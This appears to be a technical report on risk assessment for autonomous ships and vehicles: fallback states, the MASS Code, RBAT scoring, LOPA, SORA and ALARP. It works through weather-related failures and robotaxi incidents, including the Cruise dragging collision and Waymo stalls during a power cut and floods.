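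Researchers of "high-reliability organisations", including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found crews that ran complex and dangerous operations with few accidents, partly because people checked one another's work. Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow defines his terms so loosely that it is hard to tell which systems the theory covers. Complexity has also helped in some cases, such as the A320 that lost two computers to heat and needed its second type of computer. Sagan's points are best read as a reason to test each added layer for the harm it can do, which RBAT's five tests cover only partly.

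Leveson goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as specified, so counting failed barriers misses the cause. One of her examples, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, closely resembles the drone crashes. The most probable cause is that the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, their sensors briefly signalled a landing, and the software stored the signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Those sensors detected contact, as Amazon's squat switches did, so using a contact sensor does not rule out a false landing signal.

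Her alternative, developed at MIT, is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start from the losses they want to avoid and work out when each command would be unsafe, such as cutting the engines while the craft is still in the air. They then look for everything that could lead to such a command, including correct software that acts on a misleading signal.

The US nuclear industry has adopted STPA for problems that diversity did not solve. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023) argues that diverse control systems miss some shared causes, add complexity and raise costs. The institute has an interest in this view, since its members would save money by installing fewer of these systems. The guidance still calls independence and diversity useful when an engineering analysis supports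 them. Its method counts an unsafe command as a common-cause failure if the command can occur in several redundant channels.

RBAT already incorporates some of Leveson's argument. It covers systemic failures, and Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend simple designs with few interactions. Mitigation layers add some protection against causes that nobody thought of. For example, an emergency shutdown system in a process plant has its own sensors and measures process conditions such as pressure directly, so it can act whatever has gone wrong in the main controls.

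A ship is harder to protect this way, because stopping the machinery does not always make it safe. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe a supervisor that cuts power to thrusters that no longer respond properly. This supervisor is independent of the systems that failed, but whether cutting power leaves the ship safe depends heavily on what the ship is doing. It may drift for hours in open water without harm, but could run aground within minutes if it is close to a rocky shore in an onshore gale.

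## Fallback states

A fallback state is a predefined state that a machine enters when it can't stay within its operational envelope. For a ship, the safest response depends on its location, so someone has to decide beforehand what it should do when it can no longer operate normally. Bad weather can both prevent normal operation and make the fallback state unavailable.

### Degraded, unsafe or in fallback

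| Condition | Inside the envelope? | Example on the crewless cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | Yes | Rain has put the lidar outside its domain, but the cameras and radar still work, so the voyage continues |
| Unsafe state | No | Spray has covered the cameras too, and the ship is still on its old course |
| Fallback state | No, but the designers planned for this | The ship has turned its bow into the waves and is holding position |
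| Contingency plan in force | No, and the fallback state has failed or is not enough | The engines have stopped, and the master ashore calls the coastguard and a tug |

Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that a ship under manual remote control is not necessarily in a fallback state. If the designers planned for the master ashore to steer the ship through heavy rain, and it can operate safely this way, it is only degraded. A designer who lists "remote control" as the fallback state says who steers the ship but not where it should go or what it should do if the link drops.

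### Paragraphs 8.4 and 8.5 of the MASS Code

IMO describes a fallback state as an additional mitigation layer. Under paragraph 8.4.2, designers should define in advance, in testable terms, when the ship enters the state, what it does and how it recovers. "The master will take appropriate action" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "if only one of the three sensor types is within its domain, turn into the waves and hold position until two types have worked for 30 minutes".

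The ship should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea while it returns to its envelope. Designers should assess the risk of each fallback state and demonstrate that the state keeps the situation from getting worse. The state should not itself create an intolerable risk.

Under paragraph 8.4.4, a ship whose assessment shows a high enough risk should always have at least two independent fallback states available during normal operation. This is difficult because the available states change along the route. For example, a ship can anchor in a shallow bay but not in a deep fjord. Holding position and steaming to shelter need the same engines, so they would fail the previous section's tests of independence. To meet the provision, a ship would need something like the program on dynamically positioned ships that continually checks whether the remaining thrusters could hold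 position after a failure. The program would check which fallback states the ship could reach in the current weather and warn the master before the last one becomes unavailable.

A fallback state also needs its own weather limits. If the envelope ends at four-metre waves and the ship can safely hold its bow to waves of up to seven metres, the fallback state covers the range between. Above seven metres, the ship's operators should activate a contingency plan under paragraph 8.5, which does not specify what the plan should contain.

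The ship should also be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in it. In a storm, these messages may have to travel over a weakened satellite link, so it would be unwise to make the fallback state depend on anyone receiving them.

### From the first warning to recovery

A successful fallback has five steps:

1. The ship detects that it has left its envelope or is about to.
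2. Software or a person chooses a fallback state that is available and suits the problem.
3. The ship reaches that state.
4. It stays there safely for as long as necessary.
5. It recovers and resumes normal operation.

The first three steps have to fit into the time before an accident. In 2022, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl of SINTEF Ocean proposed that designers compare how long the automation can cope before a person has to act with how long that person needs to respond. The system must alert the person while the automation can still cope for longer than the person needs to respond.

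Suppose the ship is travelling at 6 knots towards a shoal one nautical mile away, which it will reach in ten minutes. Its software takes two minutes to detect that the sensor data is unreliable, the master ashore needs five to understand the situation and decide, and the ship needs two to turn away, which leaves one minute to spare. If poor visibility delays detection by two minutes, the ship runs aground even though everyone responded as planned. The designers could gain time by letting the ship turn away without waiting for the master.

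If a ship enters its fallback state when waves reach four metres and leaves it as soon as they drop below that height, it may have to re-enter it a few minutes later. Designers can prevent this by requiring calmer conditions for recovery, such as waves below three metres for an hour.

### Detecting the edge of the envelope

Detection is the weakest step because the storm often degrades the sensors meant to detect it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, described earlier, concerns this kind of failure.

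Software can assess the quality of its own input. For example, a ship's software could detect that spray has covered a lens by using the reliability scores that Park and colleagues use for camera images.

Another approach is to measure the weather with instruments that it does not impair. A ship's motion sensors can estimate wave height in complete darkness, and falling signal strength shows that rain is weakening the satellite link. These measurements still contain errors. Suppose the errors in the wave estimate are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the ship enters its fallback state when the estimate reaches 4 metres, it will fail to do so half the time in true 4-metre seas. Lowering the trigger to 3.5 metres reduces that failure rate to about 5 per cent, but the ship will also interrupt half its voyages through 3.5-metre seas, which are within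 its envelope.

A ship can also test its sensors on objects whose positions it knows. If twelve nearby ships broadcast their positions by AIS and the detection software finds only seven of them, something has degraded. Finding all twelve is weaker evidence that detection is working, because ships that carry AIS tend to be large and the software might still miss a fishing boat.

Vehicles in a fleet can share what they measure. In 2022, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described using its cars as mobile weather stations, measuring fog and raindrops to map conditions across San Francisco. A car can then receive data about a fog bank before reaching it. An autonomous ship in mid-ocean may have no vessels nearby to share measurements with it and would depend more on forecasts.

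A car that detects a problem can sometimes keep driving instead of going straight to a fallback state. Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo proposed in 2018 that a car should restrict the conditions in which it drives when a component degrades. A car with a weakened lidar might still drive, but only slowly and on certain roads. This avoids unnecessary stops if the car correctly identifies which capabilities it has lost.

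### RBAT's responses near a lee shore

RBAT's examples and checklists include most of the responses available to a ship in trouble, from an evasive manoeuvre to anchoring and an emergency tow. The table puts them in order and applies them to the crewless cargo ship at night, three nautical miles offshore, with a gale blowing towards the coast.

| Response | What it needs | In this storm |
|---|---|---|
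| Evasive manoeuvre | A known obstacle and working steering | Possible for charted rocks, doubtful for an unlit fishing boat |
| Station keeping | More thrust than the wind and waves exert | Depends on the ship's power and heading |
| Remote control | A link and a usable picture | Both are weak |
| Idling the thrusters | Room to drift | The ship drifts towards the coast |
| Shutdown and anchoring | Shallow water and good holding ground | The anchor may drag |
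| Shutdown and towing | A tug that arrives in time and a way to attach a line | Uncertain, with nobody on board to take the line |

Station keeping gets harder quickly as the wind rises, because the force of the wind is roughly:

F = ½ × ρ × A × v²

where ρ is the density of air (about 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre), A the area facing the wind and v the wind speed. A ship with 1,000 square metres of side area has to resist about 63 kilonewtons at 10 metres a second and 390 at 25. If it turns its bow to the wind and exposes only 250 square metres, the second figure falls to about 98. The fallback state should therefore specify a heading as well as a position. Waves add further forces, which this calculation leaves out.

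Idling the thrusters is useful when they are driving the ship the wrong way. But at a drift of 2 knots, the ship would still reach the coast in an hour and a half. An anchor might not prevent this, because the International Association of Classification Societies specifies anchoring equipment for temporary mooring in harbours and sheltered areas, not for stopping a drifting ship or holding one off an exposed coast in rough weather. Viking Sky's two anchors failed to hold in such conditions.

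Responses that look separate can also depend on the same fallback state. In RBAT's example of a ship with no valid voyage plan, described in the previous section, the remote operator's response to the cameras and the response to the chart alarm both end in station keeping, which the navigation system may also select. Better detection does not help if the ship lacks the thrust to hold its position. Kvinnesland and colleagues recognise that station keeping is not equally effective in every phase of a voyage, and their register of measures has a place to record whether the water is suitable for anchoring.

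A route 12 miles offshore would give the drifting ship six hours instead of one and a half. That might be enough time for a tug to arrive or for the weather to change. The route requires no additional equipment, but it doesn't help when the ship has to approach a port.

### Cars stop, ships drift and aircraft have to land

| Machine | What happens without power | What its fallback usually needs |
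|---|---|---|
| Car | It rolls to a halt | A place where other drivers will not hit it |
| Ship | It drifts | Thrust, holding ground or open water |
| Multicopter drone | It falls | Battery power and a clear landing place |
| Aeroplane | It glides for a limited distance | A suitable runway within reach |
| Crane | Its brakes hold the load in the air | Brakes that work and nobody underneath |

Weather can prevent a drone from using its fallback of returning to base, even when every part still works. Suppose a drone that flies at 12 metres a second is 3 kilometres from its base and has ten minutes of battery left. In still air it returns in just over four minutes. Against a wind of 8 metres a second it advances at only 4 metres a second, so the trip would take twelve and a half minutes and the battery runs out 600 metres short. The drone has to turn back, or choose another landing place, while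 it still has enough power.

Before departure, airline dispatchers commonly select an alternate airport, check that its forecast weather permits a landing, and have enough fuel loaded to reach it with a reserve. Some small aircraft can also select an airport automatically. Garmin's Autoland system compares airports by factors such as runway length, weather and the fuel available. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a King Air in Colorado after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. Ship designers could adopt the practice of checking the weather at the place of refuge as well as along the route.

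### The minimal risk condition on the road

For road vehicles, the equivalent of a fallback state is the minimal risk condition, which the engineering society SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads while a driver remains available. The system must ask the driver to take over in events such as bad weather, and it must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range. If the driver doesn't respond, the system waits at least ten seconds after the request before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, though it can start sooner in a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres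 per second squared. It may not move off again without manual input.

Since 2023 the regulation has permitted speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour, or 36 metres a second. At that speed the car travels about 360 metres during the ten-second handover and another 160 while it brakes. The system may therefore have to drive for half a kilometre after detecting that conditions are unsuitable. If it enters dense fog at full speed, requesting a handover is not enough, and it also needs to slow down early.

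A working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft also covers vehicles with no driver, where the automated system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

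Cruise's recall report to NHTSA traces the second movement to the software that classified collisions. It had wrongly registered a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to that by pulling over out of traffic. The engineering firm Exponent, in a review commissioned for Cruise, found that the woman's legs had been visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track her.

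Pulling over is often a good response. City officials had complained for months that stalled robotaxis were blocking fire engines, and a car that clears the lane after a minor scrape avoids that. The mistake was choosing to pull over on the basis of one uncertain diagnosis. If the software cannot identify what the car has hit, staying still is usually safer, although a car on a railway crossing might have to move.

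Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testers would be unlikely to encounter such a rare event in ordinary driving, so they have to stage it. The UN rule against moving off without manual input would have prohibited the second movement, but it covers cars with a driver, and the United States does not apply it.

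### The San Francisco power cut

When many vehicles share one operator, a single event can send them all into fallback at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage knocked out traffic signals and parts of the mobile phone network, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, confirmation requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

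The best figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that draws partly on data from Waymo. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96 per cent of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 4 per cent, about 64 cases, somebody may have had to collect the car.

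A calculation shows how a fleet can get stuck like this. The fleet size of 829 cars is real, but the other figures are invented. Suppose 20 remote staff each take half a minute to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes about seven requests a minute across the fleet, and no car waits long. In the power cut each car asks after every ten minutes of driving. The staff can now reach each car only once every 20.7 minutes (829 ÷ 40), so it drives for ten minutes and stands still for almost eleven. At any moment about 430 cars are standing in the street, and it would take 40 staff to keep up with the requests.

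The city's emergency staff, another backup for stalled cars, were busy for the same reason. Emergency operators received about 40 per cent more calls than usual. They also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another was in the way of firefighters arriving at the burning substation.

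A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Fire department records list three. SFMTA says the city's records probably miss many incidents because staff prioritized their normal duties. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

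Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending service stops new trips, but cars already on the road must still cross dark junctions or find somewhere to park. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because a test of one car at one dark signal would have revealed little wrong.

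A Waymo director told a hearing in March 2026 that the company could now inform its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars would not need to contact remote staff at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Reducing the number of requests to remote staff is probably a better remedy than adding staff to handle them. But the message might not reach the cars, because a power cut can also disable the mobile network. A mistaken message would also affect every car at once.

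Outsiders can't easily check whether the remaining staff would be enough. At the same hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per vehicle, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt. Detection worked, but the car chose a lower speed, a response suited to a degraded state, when it needed to stop.

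Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it applied weather controls and map changes on the day of the accident to keep the vehicles from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The restrictions did not prevent another failure. On 20 May an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta during a storm and got stuck. By the next day the company had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and its San Antonio service was already paused, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two further recalls, which cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and concern closed motorway lanes and police hand signals, not flooding.

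### Pausing before the storm or during it

On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped at about 10:20 a.m. in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once.

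Waymo paused its service shortly after 11 a.m., according to the local site Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and scaled back operations before the full pause. The pause came about 40 minutes after cars had begun to block streets.

Five days later, Waymo acted further in advance. On Sunday 22 November it said it would pause service across the Bay Area from 4 a.m. the next morning, citing public safety advisories and forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). Cars already in their depots can't block a flooded street and don't need help from remote staff.

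A simple rule from weather forecasting helps to decide when such a pause is worthwhile. Let p be the probability of a flood, C the cost of a pause and L the loss that the pause would prevent if the flood came. Pausing is worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If a day of stranded cars costs ten times as much as a day without service, the operator should pause whenever the chance of flooding exceeds 10 per cent. This policy is sensible even though most pauses made at a forecast of 15 per cent will prove unnecessary.

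A company that counts only its own losses will pause service too late, because much of the loss falls on other people, such as a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance. But pausing also puts people at risk, since some passengers will drive themselves instead, and human drivers get stuck in floods too. On the morning of 18 November, firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater. A robotaxi that stops in front of the water protects its passenger better than a driver who carries on, even if it blocks the lane. There are no figures comparing the two risks in the same storm.

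Suspending service beforehand is the better choice when a storm is clearly forecast and people can postpone their journeys, because it avoids depending on hundreds of cars and a limited number of remote staff in the same storm. Each vehicle still needs a working fallback state, because nobody forecast the substation fire, and Atlanta's streets flooded while cars were already out. Ships have even less opportunity to suspend service, because although an owner can keep a ship in port when the forecast is bad, a ship two days out may be too far from shelter to avoid a storm if the forecast changes.

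## Matching the number of layers to the risk

A ferry that crosses a sheltered harbour at 4 knots needs fewer safeguards than a cargo ship that crosses the North Atlantic. Paragraph 7.9 of the MASS Code requires the number of mitigation layers to be "proportional to the risk" but gives no scale, so designers have to take one from elsewhere. As the risk grows, RBAT requires more layers. Layer of protection analysis, from the process industry, instead requires a larger total reduction in the chance of an accident, and SORA, a method for drones, requires better safeguards and stronger proof that they work.

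### RBAT's three scores

RBAT scores each hazard by how bad the worst outcome could be, how often the conditions for it are present, and how well the ship's mitigations would prevent it. The severity scale for people has five levels:

| Severity | Worst effect on people |
|---|---|
| Negligible | One minor injury |
| Minor | One injury, or several minor ones |
| Significant | One serious injury, or several injuries |
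| Severe | One death, or several serious injuries |
| Catastrophic | More than one death |

Analysts choose the level assuming that no mitigation works, because they score the mitigations separately. Kvinnesland and colleagues add similar scales for the environment, damage to the ship and delays.

Exposure is low below 1 per cent of operating time, medium from 1 to 10 per cent, and high above 10 per cent. For events, the corresponding limits are one mission in a hundred and one in ten. RBAT adapts this scale from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, and applies it to each phase of the voyage separately. Fog that is present for 0.8 per cent of a whole voyage may be present for 8 per cent of the approach to port, which raises the exposure from low to medium for that phase.

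The effectiveness score depends on how many independent layers qualify and on whether the control system has built-in fault handling, meaning it can detect and isolate a failed part and switch to a spare.

| Qualifying layers | With built-in fault handling | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | Low |
| One | Medium | Moderate |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Very high | High |
| Four or more | Extremely high | Very high |

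Fault handling alone is rated Moderate at most because it protects against single hardware failures but only some design flaws. A layer counts only if it passes RBAT's qualification tests and would prevent the accident regardless of what caused the unsafe condition.

RBAT provides three example matrices, one for each exposure level, that turn severity and effectiveness into a risk level. If the risk is High, designers must reduce it whatever the cost. If it is Medium, they must make it as low as reasonably practicable. A Low risk needs no further reduction.

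Two worked examples end at Medium. In one, described earlier, a ship has no valid voyage plan and may run aground. Two of its three proposed layers qualify, so the effectiveness is High. The other comes from *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) on an earlier version of the method. A ship fails to slow down as it enters port and hits the dock. The severity is Significant, and an emergency stop and an emergency anchor again make the effectiveness High.

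In both cases, two independent layers on top of built-in fault handling were not enough for a Low rating. Kvinnesland and colleagues call a Medium result quite typical, because many situations have few independent layers. They suggest comparing the risk with that of the same failure on a ship with a normal crew, and say it may be acceptable if the two are equivalent.

### Scoring the fishing boat by day and in a storm

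Suppose again that the crewless cargo ship's navigation software has chosen a course that leads into a small fishing boat. In this invented example, fishing boats are nearby for 30 per cent of the coastal phase, calm daylight fills 40 per cent of the phase, and heavy weather at night fills 2 per cent. If boats are equally common in all conditions, the exposure is 12 per cent of the phase for calm daylight and 0.6 per cent for heavy weather at night. As described earlier, the collision-avoidance system, the radar alarm and the operator watching cameras all qualify as layers in calm daylight, but all three can fail to qualify in heavy weather at night.

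| | Calm day | Heavy weather at night |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Exposure | High | Low |
| Qualifying layers | Three | None |
| Effectiveness | Very high | Moderate at best |

The Moderate rating for night depends on the built-in fault handling, which can detect a failed computer but not a boat hidden among waves. RBAT uses Low when fault handling would have only a limited effect in the situation under study, so Low seems the fairer rating here.

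The daytime rating depends on the operator's workload. If the operator only responds to alarms instead of watching the cameras continuously, the camera layer no longer counts and the effectiveness drops to High. Kvinnesland and colleagues also consider two operators who each have to watch at least two ships. If one ship needs an operator's full attention, the other ships can lose a layer. A storm could cause problems for several ships in the same fleet on the same night, reducing both the supervision and the quality of the picture.

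### When rare weather removes layers

A low exposure score counts in the ship's favour, but in this example the rare weather also removes all three layers. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten on a calm day, and that in the storm they fail with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. If the failures are independent within each kind of weather, the comparison is:

| | Exposure | Chance that all three layers fail | Product |
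|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.00012 |
| Heavy weather at night | 0.006 | 0.32 | 0.00192 |

Exposure is 20 times lower in the storm, but the product is 16 times higher. An analyst who combines the storm's exposure with the layers' calm-day performance will badly underestimate the risk.

RBAT lets analysts split a case when different mitigations work against different causes, so they can assess the storm separately. But splitting can hide risk. Suppose heavy rain, snow and fog at night each occur during 0.8 per cent of a phase, never at the same time, and each disables the same two layers. Each case has low exposure when assessed separately, but the ship lacks those layers for 2.4 per cent of the phase, which is medium exposure. Analysts should therefore add up the time for all weather that disables the same layers before they choose a score.

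The exposure bands are also wide. Conditions present for 0.9 per cent and 0.01 per cent of operating time both count as low, although the first is 90 times as common as the second. The 2022 version of RBAT avoided this problem because it had no exposure score, but it therefore treated a danger present for an hour a year like one present every night.

### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published a standard guide to it in 2001. An analyst takes one cause and one consequence, then works through four steps:

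1. Estimate how many times a year the cause occurs.
2. Multiply this by the probability that each independent layer fails when the plant needs it.
3. Compare the result with the company's target for that consequence.
4. If the result is too high, divide it by the target to find how much more reduction the plant needs.

Analysts commonly use a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator who has enough time to respond to an alarm, and 0.01 for a relief valve or for a wall that contains spills. Automatic shutdown systems have safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 system has a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, a SIL 2 system between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on.

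For example, a faulty level controller might overfill a petrol tank once every 10 years. The operator's alarm fails one time in 10 and the wall around the tank one time in 100, so a spill escapes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year. If the company's target is 0.00001 times a year, the plant needs a further tenfold reduction, which a SIL 1 shutdown system can provide. The alarm and the shutdown system must not use the controller's level sensor.

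The same method works for the ship if the analyst treats each kind of weather separately. Suppose the navigation software steers towards a fishing boat once in ten years. With three layers that each fail one time in ten, the ship would hit a boat 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. But suppose one-tenth of these errors happen in heavy weather at night, because the software makes more mistakes when its sensors are degraded. With the failure probabilities used above, the result is:

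0.1 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.32) ≈ 0.0033

That is about once in 300 years, 33 times as often as the first estimate. The difference matters in the classical matrix that EMSA includes for cases where analysts can defend a probability:

| Times a year | Negligible | Minor | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| 0.1 to 1 | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
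| 0.01 to 0.1 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Below 0.0001 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A collision that kills several people is a Medium risk at 0.0001 times a year, so the analyst who ignored the weather could go on to weigh the cost of further safeguards. At 0.0033 times a year, the frequency with the weather included, it is a High risk and the design would have to change.

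### SORA

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) comes from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts rules for drones. Regulators use it for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need the full certification that airliners go through. In version 2.5, published in 2024, the main steps are:

1. The operator finds a ground-risk score from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. A drone up to 3 metres across, with a top speed of up to 35 metres a second, scores 5 over an area with 50 to 500 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in population density adds one point.
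2. The operator subtracts points for safeguards. A parachute, for example, can take off one point at medium robustness and two at high.
3. The operator finds the air-risk class, from a, where the drone is very unlikely to meet a crewed aircraft, to d, where it is most likely to.
4. A table combines the two results into a level from I to VI.
5. This level sets how robustly the operator must meet each of a list of safety objectives, which cover matters such as design, maintenance and training.

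A measure's robustness depends on how much safety it provides and how good the evidence for that is, and the weaker of the two determines the rating. An operator therefore gets no points for an excellent parachute if the only evidence is the operator's own declaration.

With a parachute of medium robustness, the drone in the example scores 4, which leads to level III in air-risk class b. Over a town with ten times as many people per square kilometre, it scores 5 and reaches level IV. SORA does not require the drone's design to suit adverse environmental conditions at levels I and II, but requires this with medium robustness at level III and high robustness from level IV. Flying over more people therefore requires better evidence that the drone can cope with rain, wind and ice, even if the number of safeguards stays the same.

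Ship designers could use this idea to tell strong layers from weak ones without estimating a failure probability for each. But SORA's points can also fail to reflect a shared cause. A drone that descends by parachute at 5 metres a second from a height of 100 metres drifts 200 metres in a wind of 10 metres a second. The wind could carry it from an empty field to a busy street, so the operator has to allow for drift when choosing the buffer zone around the flight area.

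### Counting layers or estimating probabilities

RBAT's developers chose to count layers because, as EMSA explains, the probability of control-related failures is inherently difficult to predict. A design flaw is usually present from the first day or introduced by a modification, and it stays hidden until particular circumstances reveal it (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025, *RBAT Part 3 Method development*). Engineers can't measure its failure rate as they would for a bearing that wears out.

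*Union submission to the 107th session* (2023), a draft proposal to IMO from the European Commission and the EU's member states, says that software can meet far too many combinations of circumstances to test them all. The Commission and member states also expect that building ships' control software to the strictest industrial standards could be extremely cumbersome and require components that the maritime industry can't get. An independent layer may stop an accident caused by a software flaw even if nobody knows how likely the flaw was.

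The main objection to counting layers is that it treats weak and strong ones alike. Two independent layers that each fail one time in three will both fail one time in nine, but RBAT would rate them High with built-in fault handling. A single layer that fails one time in a thousand would rate only Medium, although it is about 110 times less likely to let the accident happen. Qualification should remove very weak layers, but it is pass or fail, and RBAT sets no maximum failure rate for passing.

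RBAT allows some exceptions. For example, an emergency stop may count as two levels if it reaches performance level d in ISO 13849, a machinery standard. That level means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, but the figure covers only equipment faults. A reliable stop circuit doesn't help the system detect a boat in the rain, so a designer shouldn't claim the extra level in a storm unless detection also works in those conditions.

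Counting layers still involves probabilities. Kvinnesland and colleagues base the rule of one level per layer on IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, under which analysts may credit an ordinary control layer with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Three layers in RBAT therefore correspond roughly to the 0.001 in the LOPA example. In practice, LOPA lets analysts replace the default figure whenever they have better evidence, whereas RBAT treats this as an exception that needs a special argument.

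The case against estimating probabilities is weaker for weather than for software flaws. The EU proposal places the impact of the environment among the failures that traditional risk assessment can analyse. RBAT puts a system that can't cope with wind or waves in the same category as design flaws, but failures in heavy rain are common enough for testers to measure. It therefore makes sense to count layers against software flaws, but to use measured failure rates to decide which layers count in which weather. For example, a layer that misses half the boats in storm trials should not count in a storm, however well it works on a calm day.

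### When another layer stops paying

The test of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) has its roots in English law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Kvinnesland and colleagues interpret "reasonable" as cost-effective and refer designers to IMO's guidelines on formal safety assessment, which use this measure:

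cost per death averted = cost of the measure ÷ reduction in expected deaths

The guidelines give 3 million US dollars per death averted as an example threshold. A measure that costs less than this is normally worth adopting.

In this invented example, a ship with no layers would cause five deaths in collisions over its working life, one-tenth of them in heavy weather at night. Each layer costs $1 million over that period and fails one time in ten in the conditions it is designed for. A fair-weather layer does nothing in heavy weather at night, while an all-weather layer works equally well there and in fair weather.

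| Layers | Expected deaths | Cost per death averted by the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | |
| One fair-weather | 0.95 | $0.25 million |
| Two fair-weather | 0.545 | $2.5 million |
| Three fair-weather | 0.505 | $25 million |
| Two fair-weather and one all-weather | 0.055 | $2.0 million |

Once a system has two fair-weather layers, a third is a poor investment because nearly all the remaining deaths occur in storms. An all-weather layer at the same price is still worth buying. A designer who considers only the third fair-weather layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the risk is already as low as reasonably practicable.

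The order of purchase matters too. If the designers buy the all-weather layer second, expected deaths fall to 0.095 at a total cost of $2 million. Three fair-weather layers cost $3 million and leave more than five times as many expected deaths. Adding another fair-weather layer after the all-weather one would cost about $25 million per death averted, so the designers could reasonably stop at two layers.

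A cheaper measure may reduce the risk as much as an additional layer, without any new equipment. For example, a route that avoids fishing grounds in bad weather reduces exposure and may require only some extra fuel and time. An additional layer would then prevent fewer deaths, so designers should compare it with rerouting before they buy it.

The result depends heavily on how much disproportion the authority accepts. British safety analysts have sometimes used factors of up to about ten for high risks. A factor of ten would raise the threshold from $3 million to $30 million, so even the third fair-weather layer would pass. But the all-weather layer would still avert about 12 times as many deaths for the same money.
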